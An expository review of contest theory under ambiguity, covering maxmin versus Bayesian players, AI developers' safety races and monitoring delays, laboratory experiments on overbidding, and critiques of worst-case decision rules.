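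A often wants the same policy as B, since both gain when the contest is less intense. Knowing more can even hurt A. When B knows that A is unsure of B's strength, A spends more against a weak B than it would with full knowledge, and this discourages B. A law that forces disclosure can therefore make lobbying or campaigning more wasteful.

A maxmin A already behaves as if B were strong, so a strong B has nothing to gain or lose by proving its strength. A weak B's best choice depends on A's value. If A's value is 36, a weak B stays silent, because A is discouraged and exerts an effort of 7.0, which would rise to 8.7 if it knew B was weak. If A's value is 81, a weak B reveals itself, and A's effort falls from 20.0 to 14.6. The weaker A cannot infer from silence that B is weak, because a strong B would have no reason to speak either.

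In *Showing Off or Laying Low?*, Denter, Morgan and Sisak (2022) model a newcomer who can spend resources to demonstrate talent to an incumbent before they compete. In equilibrium, only an exceptionally talented newcomer does so, and both sides gain because the incumbent stops wasting effort on a contest it will probably lose. Such a newcomer would not need to demonstrate its talent to a maxmin incumbent who already feared facing a rival that strong.

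Kovenock and colleagues find that when firms decide separately, each does better to keep its information to itself, whatever the other firm does, although with independent values the whole industry may agree to share. Rivals can also spy, and Chen (2017), in *Spying in Contests*, finds that players gain most from spying that is informative but not perfect.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a Soviet bluff from the cold war. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping the United States would think itself too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the claim came without proof, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

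South Africa built its nuclear weapons in secret. It assembled the first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, and no rival began a race in response.

Emery-Xu and colleagues read these cases as support for their model, but they chose them as illustrations, and the missile build-up is evidence more about effort than about safety. The build-up does fit the idea that a boast can backfire. Boasting to a maxmin rival is useless if the rival already feared that much, and a boast that exceeds the rival's fears makes the worst case worse. In the safety race, the rival then cuts corners. In a contest of effort, such a boast helps the boaster only if it makes the rival give up.

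### When a firm cannot see its rival stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of the AI companies Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would prefer to slow down if their competitors did too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that share a risk of disaster and ask what each firm would need to see to slow down. In their model, a firm that stops cannot start again.

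If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race goes no further than the first point at which a firm that is level with its rival would choose to stop if the rival's technology stayed where it was. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

Now suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. In the meantime the rival keeps advancing, which takes profits from the firm that stopped and keeps the risk of disaster alive. If the delay is long enough, stopping first is not worth it, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster. For the case where both firms would already prefer to stop together, this happens when the average delay exceeds

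(*d* − *a* + *b*)/(*ra*),

where *d* is the yearly rate of disaster, *a* is how fast a firm's profits grow with its own progress, *b* is how fast they shrink with its rival's and *r* is the interest rate. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, *d* is 1, *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.25 and *r* is 0.1, so the delay would have to average 15 years.

With shorter delays, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping, but each would rather stop second, so they fight a short war of attrition. If the average delay is a month, the firm that stops second gains about 5 per cent of what both would have had by stopping together at once, while both lose about 6 per cent for each month they hold out. Fudenberg and Koh prove that with fast detection, the expected overshoot past the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

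Their firms are Bayesian. The effect of worst-case beliefs would depend on what a firm doubts. Suppose a firm is sure that its rival would stop after noticing that the firm had stopped, but has no idea how long the rival will otherwise hold out. Its worst case is a rival who never stops first, so it gains nothing by waiting. With a one-month delay, stopping now is worth about 9 times the firm's current yearly profit, compared with 1.2 times for racing forever. The firm therefore stops at once, much as the maxmin players in Stong's war of attrition gave up sooner.

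The result reverses if the firm doubts that its rival would stop at all. Fudenberg and Koh add a type of firm that never stops, whatever it sees. In their example, with an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on the chance that the rival is a reasonable firm:

| Chance that the rival is reasonable | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Every equilibrium ends in disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Reasonable firms may stop at once or race for ever |
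| Above 17% | Reasonable firms may stop at once, and there is a limit on how likely they are to race for ever |

At 50 per cent, the chance that two reasonable firms race for ever is at most about 4 per cent.

A firm does worse against a rival that never stops, whatever the firm does, so a maxmin firm would act on the lowest chance it thinks possible that its rival would stop. If it thinks that chance could be anywhere from 3 to 95 per cent, it races, and so does an equally reasonable rival with the same suspicions. Even with instant detection, the chance would have to be above about 5 per cent for a firm to stop, because monitoring can confirm that a rival has stopped but not that it would have stopped.

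Faster monitoring can do harm. If the chance of a reasonable rival is about 8 per cent, both firms stopping at once is an equilibrium when the average monitoring delay is three years. With delays between about 7 months and 2.3 years, the only equilibrium is to race for ever, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. With delays below 7 months, stopping first is worthwhile and restraint is possible again.

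### Models that rivals have not yet seen

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption that stopping is permanent. The hidden information is a firm's progress. A firm develops a new model internally and deploys it after a fixed lag. The model earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed.

Two firms can hold themselves to the pace of safety research by threatening to race for ever if either is caught racing. The longer racing goes undetected, the weaker this threat becomes, and a formula gives the longest lag at which it still works. In one example, a firm racing at full speed raises its own profits by 40 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 20 per cent, safety research moves at half of full speed, and firms discount the future at 30 per cent a year.

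| Yearly risk of disaster when ahead of safety | Longest lag at which both can keep pace |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | 3.1 years |
| 18% | 7.1 years |
| 20% or more | Any lag |

These firms are not maxmin players either, because in equilibrium each correctly believes that its rival is keeping pace in private. The threat would still be credible under worst-case beliefs. Fudenberg and Koh show that in the cases where the threat is needed, a firm that catches its rival racing does best to race too, whatever else the rival may be hiding. But a maxmin firm might not keep pace. The next table gives its payoffs, as multiples of its current yearly profit, when the risk is 15 per cent. Either firm starts to race as soon as it finds the other racing.

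| Lag and choice | Rival is really keeping pace | Rival is secretly racing |
|---|---|---|
| One year: keep pace | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| One year: race | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| One month: keep pace | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| One month: race | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A firm that cannot assign a probability to secret racing will race, because its worst-case payoff is 4.0 if it races and 3.4 if it keeps pace. Two such firms would race even if neither had been cheating. Shortening the lag from a year to a month raises the worst-case payoff from keeping pace to 3.9. Such a firm would still race, but it would lose very little by trusting a rival that cheats. With a lag of a year, a firm keeps pace only if the lowest probability it gives to its rival being honest is above 51 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for a lag of a month.

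Monitoring helps these suspicious firms more than those in *Racing to Ruin* because a firm that has slowed down can speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by hosting an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The evaluator would need direct access to unreleased models and the trust of both firms. If its report might be false, a maxmin firm would still plan for the same secret race.

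## Do people in experiments behave as the models say?

People in laboratory contests usually spend more than the Nash equilibrium, often by half or more. Worst-case reasoning cannot explain this, because two equal players who fear the worst about each other's spending should spend less than the equilibrium. It may still affect how much people spend, but testing this requires comparing people who know the odds with people who do not, which few contest experiments have done.

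### Overspending

In a typical experiment, subjects receive tokens and use them to buy lottery tickets for a prize. If two players compete for a prize worth 100, the Nash equilibrium is to spend 25 each. Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy (2019), in *That's the ticket*, collected results from 37 papers on such contests. Average spending exceeded the equilibrium in 51 of the 53 treatments listed, and by 53 per cent in the median treatment.

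The excess over equilibrium spending grows with the number of players. In the experiment in *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests* (Lim, Matros and Turocy, 2014), pairs spent 30 per cent more than the equilibrium amount, groups of four 59 per cent more, and groups of nine 230 per cent more. Together, the nine players spent nearly three times the value of the prize. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2023) reanalyses 39 results from 30 studies and finds that each extra player adds about 20 percentage points to the excess.

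Kelsey and Melkonyan suggested that optimism about rivals could cause overspending when there are more than two players. But beliefs about rivals cannot explain spending more than a quarter of the prize in a lottery contest, because the best response is never higher, whatever the rivals spend. Averaging over possible rivals does not change this, so the limit applies to Bayesians, maxmin players and optimists.

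A player who cares only about expected earnings should never spend more than 25 on a prize of 100. In a contest between two equal players, the equilibrium is already 25, so no belief about the rival can explain spending more. In the groups of nine, the average player spent about 33.

Other explanations do not depend on beliefs about rivals:

- **Enjoyment of winning.** If winning is worth an extra 50 to each of two players, they treat the prize as 150 and spend 37.5 each.
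- **Wanting to beat the rival.** Two players who care only about the difference between their earnings spend 50 each.
- **Mistakes.** Someone who chose at random between 0 and 100 would spend 50 on average. The equilibrium is much lower than this, and falls as the number of players rises, so errors raise spending most in large groups. Lim and colleagues found that models of players who choose better options more often, but not always, fit their data.

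Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in their survey *Experimental Research on Contests*, add impulsiveness, slow learning and cognitive ability to the list. Kelsey and Melkonyan also mention loss aversion and misjudged probabilities.

Spending also depends on how experimenters describe the contest. In *That's the ticket*, 192 students in Britain and the United States played 30 rounds in groups of four for a prize of 160 pence. The equilibrium spending was 30 pence. Half the students read a formula for their chance of winning, as in most earlier experiments, and spent 51.7 pence on average. The other half bought numbered raffle tickets and saw the winning number, and they spent 40.7. Both groups had the same reasons to doubt what their rivals would do, but the raffle cut spending above the equilibrium by about half.

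Experience also seems to reduce overspending. Chowdhury and Marini found more of it in contests that subjects played only once than in repeated contests with changing opponents. But the difference was clear only after they controlled for each country's ethnic, linguistic and religious diversity, and their data covered only five countries. *Selection in Contests* reports that competition became less intense when the experimenters replaced subjects who did badly with new ones.

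Individual choices vary widely around these averages. In the formula version of the raffle experiment, the standard deviation was 46, almost as large as the average. Kelsey and Melkonyan argue that a mix of optimists and pessimists could produce such variation, but so could differences in risk aversion or in the enjoyment of winning.

In Stong's model of the all-pay auction, ambiguity makes strong players bid more and weak players bid less. *Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests* describes an experiment in which many subjects in all-pay auctions bid either very little or so much that they could expect a loss even if they won. But bids cluster at the extremes in other all-pay auctions too, including ones where players must randomise in equilibrium. A test of Stong's model would have to check whether the high bids came from the strong players, and whether the gap between strong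 and weak players' bids widened when subjects did not know the odds.

### How people respond to a strong rival

The effect of fearing a strong rival depends on how a player would respond to one, and experiments on that response partly agree with the theory. The 2024 survey reports that in uneven contests weaker contestants become discouraged and try less, which can lead stronger contestants to try less too, though by a smaller amount.

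People may respond more crudely than the smooth best-response curve implies. In *Sequential Contests*, one player spent first and the other could see the amount before responding. First movers spent about half of what the prize was worth to them. Second movers often dropped out, matched the first mover's spending or spent slightly more, regardless of how much they valued the prize. If people respond this way, fear of a strong rival might lead them either to give up or to match the spending they fear.

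### Hidden and visible spending

Seeing a rival's spending should remove any doubt about what that rival will do. Kelsey and Melkonyan use this idea to interpret an experiment that Godoy and co-authors published in 2015, in which two players competed for a prize of 100. The players spent more when one moved first and the other could see how much that player spent than when both moved at once. Kelsey and Melkonyan argue that players who move at the same time are less sure what the other will do, and that ambiguity lowers spending in a two-player contest.

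The details of the experiment favour another explanation. Each treatment had 20 subjects, who played 30 rounds. In some treatments subjects kept the same opponent throughout, and in others they changed opponents. The experimenters also varied whether a coin toss decided the winner or nobody received the prize when neither player spent anything.

Spending fell below the equilibrium only when players moved at the same time, stayed in the same pairs, and had a coin toss decide who got an unclaimed prize. Subjects then spent about 16.5 on average, compared with the equilibrium of 25. When players still moved at the same time but nobody received an unclaimed prize, they spent about 34.

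Ambiguity does not explain this difference, because the rival's spending was equally hidden in both cases. Godoy and co-authors suggest that the pairs learned to cooperate. If both players spend nothing and a coin decides, each expects to earn 50, twice what they earn in equilibrium. Cooperation is harder to sustain if spending nothing also destroys the prize.

The experiment also included a version in which one player moved first but the other could not see how much the first had spent. Players in this version have the same reasons to doubt their rivals as when both move at once, so the ambiguity explanation implies similar spending. Godoy and co-authors found that overspending returned whenever any of the three conditions was missing, including when players moved simultaneously.

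### An ambiguous prize

The clearest evidence on ambiguity in contests concerns ambiguity about the prize rather than about the rival. In *Contests with Ambiguous Prizes*, Deck, Hathaway and colleagues (2025) measured subjects' attitudes to risk and ambiguity, then had them compete for prizes whose value was certain, risky with known odds, or ambiguous with unknown odds.

In their model, ambiguity affects a player directly, by changing how much the prize seems to be worth, and indirectly, by changing what the player expects its rival to spend. These effects can work against each other. Suppose two maxmin players each think the expected value of the prize could be anything from 60 to 140. If they were sure it was 100, each would spend 25. A maxmin player who values it at 60, but expects the rival still to spend 25, would cut its spending to 13.7. But the rival has the same doubt and cuts back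 too. This makes the contest closer, so the player raises its spending slightly, and both end up spending 15.

Deck and colleagues found that subjects spent significantly less on an ambiguous prize than on a risky one, but more on a risky prize than on a certain one. A player who maximises expected earnings would spend the same on a risky prize and a certain one with equal average values, so the second result needs another explanation. The difference in spending between a certain prize and an ambiguous one therefore combines an increase due to risk with a decrease due to ambiguity, and an experiment that compared only those two could miss the effect of ambiguity or get its direction wrong.

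The result fits the models in which doubt about the market leads firms to hold back. It does not show how people would respond to doubt about a rival's strength. An ambiguous prize makes success less attractive at every level of spending, whereas a strong rival can make extra spending either more or less useful.

### Unknown numbers of rivals and winners

Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2016), in *Contests with group size uncertainty*, studied lottery contests in which each of a fixed number of potential players took part with a known probability, so subjects did not know how many rivals they had. Subjects overspent much less when they did not know the number of rivals and had a real chance of being alone.

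In theory, a player's spending in such contests first rises and then falls as the others become more likely to join. Suppose the prize is 100 and there are five potential players. In equilibrium, a player who takes part spends 14.2 if each of the others joins with a probability of 20 per cent, 20.3 if the probability is 50 per cent, and 16 if everyone is certain to join. Spending is lower in the first case because a player who takes part has no rival about 41 per cent of the time, and in the last case because each player is well behind the other four combined.

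Subjects knew the odds in this experiment, so it tested their response to risk. If they did not know the probability of a rival joining, a maxmin player would assume that all four rivals had joined and spend 16. A Bayesian would spend less than that if she thought the probability was 20 per cent, and more if she thought it was 50 per cent. No experimenter seems to have tried this version.

*How Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Tournaments Affect Gender Differences in Competitive Behavior* (Balafoutas and Sutter, 2019) reports an experiment in which subjects could choose to compete in tournaments where the number of winners was known, uncertain with known odds, or ambiguous, with unknown odds. Ambiguity significantly improved the performance of men who chose to compete but made no difference to women's. Men also became more willing to compete. A maxmin player would assume few winners, which makes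 competing less attractive, so the men's choices look more like optimism than caution.

Experiments with other games give mixed results. Many people will accept a lower expected payoff to avoid depending on what another person chooses, as if they feared that person's choice. But Kelsey and Melkonyan cite Halevy's (2007) experiments with urns like Ellsberg's and Ivanov's (2011) experiments with games between people as evidence that a substantial share of subjects are optimistic about ambiguity. If a group contains both kinds of people, their responses could cancel out in the average, so experimenters need to measure each subject's attitude to ambiguity, as Deck and colleagues did.

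### A race between safe and unsafe development

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) study safety directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people online to play two companies racing to develop a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 of the 471 people they recruited.

In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in every round, earning 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. After five rounds, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100, or each got 50 if they were level.

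A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback in which they would lose all earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk, much as only the winner's technology could cause a disaster in the basic safety race.

Players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 each. If one of them switched to Unsafe for one round, that player would win outright, with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and could expect to earn about 99. But if both always chose Unsafe, each could expect only 6.8.

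From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the hypothesis that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60. They also expected attitudes to risk to predict choices. The data supported neither hypothesis.

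They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players followed their rivals. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This fits the safety race, where a careless rival makes a player less careful, but players may simply have been retaliating.

The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simplest analysis that includes race position, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but the effect was not significant at the 5 per cent level. A more detailed analysis lets the effect of position depend on what both players did in the previous round. The next table gives its estimates as the change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step a player is behind.

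| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe, per step behind |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | +34% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | +8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | −16% |
| Both chose Unsafe | −19% |

Being behind made players less likely to choose Safe mainly when both had just chosen Safe. That estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. Players chose Unsafe in more than half of all rounds, so the situations in the bottom two rows were more common.

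These figures could understate the effect of falling behind. People who like to take risks choose Unsafe more often and so get ahead, which makes leaders look reckless even if leading makes people more careful. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their estimates are associations, not causal effects. An experiment could separate the effect of a player's position from that of their taste for risk by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

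The results therefore give only weak support to the prediction that a player who is behind cuts back on safety. They do not show what a player does when it only fears being behind, because the players could see each other's progress, past choices and accumulated risk after every round. Each player was unsure what the rival would do next, but not how strong the rival was.

### The experiment nobody has run

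A direct test would compare how people behave in a race when they know the odds that a rival is strong with how they behave when they don't. No published experiment appears to have done this.

The safety race used earlier would suit such a test. Subjects would have a capability of 1 and face a computer-controlled rival with a safety level of 0.5 and a capability of either 0.5 or 1.5. One group would learn that the two capabilities were equally likely, another only that both were possible, and a third that the rival's capability was 1.5. With a decisiveness of 10 and an enmity of 0.5, Bayesians should choose a safety level of 0.84 in the first group and 0.35 in the third. People in the second group should behave like the third group if they are maxmin players, or like the first if they treat unknown odds as even. Computer-controlled rivals would also rule out cooperation and retaliation, which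 make the experiments above hard to interpret.

A test of effort would be harder, because the models often imply small differences and people's choices vary a lot. In the lottery contest with a prize of 100 and a rival who spends either 9 or 25, a maxmin player spends 25 and a Bayesian who thinks the two equally likely spends 22.6. If subjects varied as much as those in the raffle experiment and each made one choice, an experiment would need about 1,400 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If the rival instead spends either 1 or 64, the maxmin player spends 16 and the Bayesian 10, and just over 200 people in each group would be enough. An experiment with a few dozen subjects per group could easily find no effect of ambiguity on effort even if every subject followed the theory apart from random variation.

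## Is maxmin a sensible rule against an unknown rival?

Experimental evidence that people plan for the worst rival would not show that they should. Critics argue that the maxmin rule is just pessimism, that its results depend on a set of priors nobody can justify, that it makes people abandon their own plans, and that it discards everything except the worst case.

### Is it only pessimism?

In the lottery contest with strong and weak players, a player does worse against a strong rival than a weak one, whatever effort they choose. A maxmin player who thinks the chance of a strong rival is between 10 and 90 per cent therefore exerts the same effort as a Bayesian who puts it at 90 per cent.

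Ordinary evidence does not make the Bayesian's belief differ from the maxmin player's worst case either. Suppose both learn something that is twice as likely to be true of a weak rival as of a strong one. Bayes's rule halves the odds of a strong rival under every prior, so the highest prior still gives the highest posterior. The Bayesian's belief and the maxmin player's worst case both fall from 90 to 82 per cent.

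The critics' point extends to decisions where no single prior is worst for every option. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, shows that someone who follows the statistician Abraham Wald's approach, including his worst-case rule, always chooses as if maximising expected utility under some prior. In developer A's licensing decision, for example, A's best choice when it could randomise was to license with probability 0.8 and spend 10 otherwise. A Bayesian who thinks B is strong with probability 56 per cent values licensing and spending 10 equally, at 17.6, and spending 30 at 17, so would be willing to randomise in the same way.

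An observer who sees several decisions can tell a Bayesian from a maxmin player. Suppose that A can trade an asset that pays 100 if B is strong and nothing otherwise, and that A has no other stake in B. A Bayesian who thinks B is strong with probability 40 per cent buys at any price below 40 and sells at any price above it. A maxmin player who thinks the probability is between 20 and 60 per cent buys below 20, sells above 60 and does nothing in between. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, credit this result to Dow and da Costa Werlang, but find that it depends on traders knowing the price. If traders must place limit orders, which set in advance the prices at which they will trade, an observer again cannot distinguish ambiguity-averse investors from expected-utility maximisers.

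A Bayesian and a maxmin player also respond differently to evidence of unknown quality. Suppose that A starts with even odds that B is strong and hears a rumour about B every month. Each rumour is right with a probability between 50 and 70 per cent, which may change from month to month. A Bayesian who assumes 60 per cent lets a rumour of strength and a rumour of weakness cancel out. A maxmin player who updates every prior takes the worst case each time, treating rumours of strength as 70 per cent reliable and rumours of weakness as 50 per cent reliable, which makes the latter uninformative. After three of each, the Bayesian is back at 50 per cent, while the maxmin player plans as if B were strong with probability 93 per cent. No Bayesian could revise beliefs this way, because if one of two possible rumours raises a probability, the other must lower it.

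### Which rivals belong in the set?

A maxmin player's behaviour depends on which priors it considers possible, and a wide enough set leads to extreme choices. A player in the lottery contest drops out if its set includes every probability, up to certainty, that the rival spends 100. If the rival spends 9, the player gives up an expected payoff of 49 by dropping out. A Bayesian who puts a 1 per cent chance on the rival spending 100, and otherwise expects 9, still spends close to 21, the best response to 9.

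Limiting the doubt makes the maxmin player less extreme. Suppose the player considers every distribution that puts probability of at least 1 − δ on the rival who spends 9. In the worst case, the rest of the probability falls on a rival so strong that extra effort is useless. The player then spends √(900(1 − δ)) − 9.

| Doubt (δ) | Effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21.0 |
| 10% | 19.5 |
| 20% | 17.8 |
| 50% | 12.2 |
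| 91% or more | 0 |

What counts as extreme varies between contests. In the patent race with a running cost, a firm with no idea how fast its rival could be does as much research as is ever worthwhile, spending nearly $50 million a year. In the safety race, if the rival's safety is 0.5, fear of an ever stronger rival never pushes a player's safety below 0.35, about the level it chooses against a rival with a capability of 1.5.

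A player with a record of similar rivals can base the set of beliefs on data. Suppose that 10 of 20 comparable firms were strong. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of strong firms runs from 27 to 73 per cent. If a strong rival spends 64 and a weak one spends 9, a maxmin player who uses this range spends 18.7. If 100 of 200 firms were strong, the range narrows to 43 to 57 per cent and the player spends 19.5, close to the 19.8 of a Bayesian who is sure of even odds. But the choice of 95 per cent is a judgement, and in a race for a new technology there may be no comparable firms.

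Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set of priors from a person's choices, so their theorem does not help someone who has yet to choose. Defenders of maxmin can fairly reply that a Bayesian's single prior is no easier to justify. Still, a maxmin player in a contest responds only to the edge of the set, where the evidence is usually weakest.

### Keeping to a plan

Even with an agreed set of priors, a maxmin player may make a plan and then abandon it for reasons they could have foreseen. Suppose an Ellsberg urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The player can take a bet that pays $100 on red or yellow. Alternatively, they can pay $1 for a bet that pays $100 on yellow or on a second colour, red or black, which they choose after hearing whether the ball is yellow. They pay the dollar and plan to pick black, because a bet on black or yellow has a known expected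 value of $67.

They then hear that the ball is not yellow. The chance that it is red could now be anything from one third to 1, and the chance that it is black anything from 0 to two thirds, so they pick red. They end up with "red or yellow" and are a dollar worse off than if they had taken that bet at the start, whichever ball comes out.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use examples like this to argue that ambiguity aversion is a mistake people would regret once they saw its consequences. People who foresee the reversal can avoid it by refusing to hear about the ball, and may even pay not to hear. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who chose not to look at the data should feel embarrassed.

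They also criticise a remedy from Hanany and Klibanoff, in which people discard any priors that would overturn their plan, because it allows two people who hear the same news to hold different beliefs solely because one of them has a sunk cost.

In reply, Siniscalchi argues in *Two out of three ain't bad* that a theory of ambiguity cannot fully have three attractive properties at once. It would have to allow every attitude to ambiguity, make people judge each situation only by what can still happen, and make them carry out their plans. On this view, information still has positive value, but someone who refuses it values being committed to a plan more. Siniscalchi agrees that a person who fails to foresee the reversal is not behaving rationally. Hill (2020) goes further and argues that economists have formalised consistency over time wrongly, and that a better definition removes the conflict.

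The usual way to make maxmin players keep to their plans is to enlarge their set of priors until it is "rectangular". A set is rectangular if, whenever one prior in it gives the odds of hearing each piece of news and others give the odds after each piece, the prior that combines them is also in the set. In *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2002), Epstein and Schneider prove that maxmin players who update every prior by Bayes's rule keep to their plans exactly when their set is rectangular.

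In the safety race, the player whose informant might always lie planned a safety level of 0.84 but cut it to 0.35 after either report. Making the set of priors rectangular requires adding a prior that combines the one in which a "weak" report is a lie with the one in which a "strong" report is true. Under this combined prior, the rival is strong whatever the informant reports, although the player knows that the rival is equally likely to be strong or weak. The player now chooses 0.35 from the start, so it never changes its mind, but it loses as much as it lost by reading the report.

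The repair also makes the player's caution depend on the news it expects. The same player, with the same knowledge of its rival but no informant, would choose 0.84. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that in Ellsberg's urn the enlarged set reverses the usual choice of "black or yellow", and conclude that it is not always reasonable to require consistency. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should cover every way news might arrive.

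Rectangular sets cause less trouble when the doubt is about the next step in a process. In Epstein and Schneider's simplest example, a quantity rises or falls by one each period, with odds that are uncertain and may change. Suppose a rival's lead changes this way every quarter, and the chance of a rise is always between 40 and 60 per cent. A player who fears a growing lead plans for 60 per cent in every quarter. It then puts the probability that the lead will have grown after ten quarters at 63 per cent, compared with 38 per cent if rises and falls were equally likely. News about one quarter does not change the odds it fears for the next, so it has no reason to revise its plan. Hellmann and Thijssen also use a rectangular set, which allows slow market growth followed by fast growth, so the leading firm can anticipate that it will switch from fearing the market to fearing its competitor.

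Consistency restricts other models too. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) finds that a similar condition applies to the main alternative to maxmin, described below. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that under standard assumptions, people who evaluate plans recursively must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion. Roughly, adding the same sure benefit to every outcome cannot make them more willing to accept ambiguity.

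### Regret and the worst case

A maxmin player ignores how well a choice does when the worst case does not happen. Minimax regret takes this into account. A player's regret is the best payoff it could have had against the actual rival minus the payoff it gets, and the player chooses the effort that minimizes its largest possible regret.

Suppose that the prize is 100 and the rival spends either 9 or 64. The best possible payoffs are 49 and 4. Effort between the two best responses, 16 and 21, causes some regret in both cases, and the largest regret is smallest when the two are equal:

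49 − *u*(*x*, 9) = 4 − *u*(*x*, 64).

This gives an effort of 19.2.

| Rule | Effort | Payoff if rival spends 9 | Payoff if rival spends 64 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 16.0 | 48.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Minimax regret | 19.2 | 48.88 | 3.88 | 0.12 |
| Bayesian, even odds | 19.8 | 48.95 | 3.83 | 0.17 |

The maxmin player gives up 0.88 against the weaker rival to gain 0.12 against the stronger one. Both amounts are small because payoffs in a lottery contest are flat. In the safety race, the player with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.35 under maxmin, 0.81 under minimax regret and 0.84 as a Bayesian with even odds. Cutting corners hardly helps against the strong rival and wastes a likely win against the weak one. The minimax-regret player is therefore almost as careful as the Bayesian, without assuming any odds.

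Several economists and computer scientists have studied games in which players minimize their maximum regret. In *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty* (Renou and Schlag, 2008), players are unsure whether their opponents are rational and what those opponents expect. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* applies minimax regret to games in which players cannot put probabilities on each other's types.

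The drawback is that the player's choice can depend on an option it rejects. Suppose the player could also leave the contest for a deal worth 30 if the rival is strong and nothing if the rival is weak. The player rejects the deal because taking it could cause a regret of 49. But the deal raises the best possible payoff against the strong rival from 4 to 30, so competing against that rival now causes a regret of at least 26. To minimize this regret, the player cuts its effort from 19.2 to 16. The maxmin player and the Bayesian also reject the deal, but neither changes its effort.

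### Smooth ambiguity aversion

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let players be cautious without looking only at the worst case. A player considers several probability distributions π possible and gives each a weight μ(π), according to how likely it thinks that distribution is to be the right one. It then values a choice at

the sum over π of μ(π) · φ(E_π[*u*]).

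E_π[*u*] is the expected payoff if π is right, and φ is an increasing function. If φ is linear, the player is a Bayesian who averages over the distributions. If φ is concave, a gain in expected payoff adds less than an equal loss takes away, so the player dislikes not knowing which distribution is right.

Suppose the player in the same contest gives equal weight to two possibilities, that the rival is certain to spend 9 or certain to spend 64. Let φ(*z*) = −e^(−*az*), where a higher *a* means more aversion to ambiguity. The last column of the table gives the sure payoff the player would accept instead of the contest.

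| Ambiguity aversion (*a*) | Effort | Value placed on the contest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bayesian) | 19.8 | 26.4 |
| 0.02 | 18.8 | 21.5 |
| 0.05 | 17.3 | 15.8 |
| 0.1 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| No limit (maxmin) | 16.0 | 4.0 |

Klibanoff and colleagues stress that their model, unlike a set of priors, separates a player's beliefs (μ) from its aversion to ambiguity (φ). But the player needs a probability for each distribution, which someone who cannot form a prior may not have. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, provide axioms for the smooth model and study the case where the player believes that data could reveal the true distribution. That case suits a firm that meets many rivals better than one that faces a single unfamiliar rival.

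Hanany and colleagues define equilibrium for games between such players by requiring each player's plan to be optimal at every point where the player might have to act. They show that this requirement is equivalent to assuming that players update by a particular generalisation of Bayes's rule, and that an equilibrium exists in every finite game of this kind. The updated beliefs can depend on the player's plan, so Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint about Hanany and Klibanoff's remedy applies here too.

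They also find that ambiguity aversion leaves the set of possible equilibria unchanged if players can hold any beliefs, but adds new equilibria if players must share the same beliefs. Lo's game of restraint and attack shows why. Suppose both players give equal weight to a 40 and a 60 per cent chance that the hidden state favours player 1. With *a* = 2, each values attack at 4.9 and so prefers mutual restraint, which gives 5. Two Bayesians who share a prior cannot both prefer restraint, but two who disagree can, if each thinks the state probably favours the other player.

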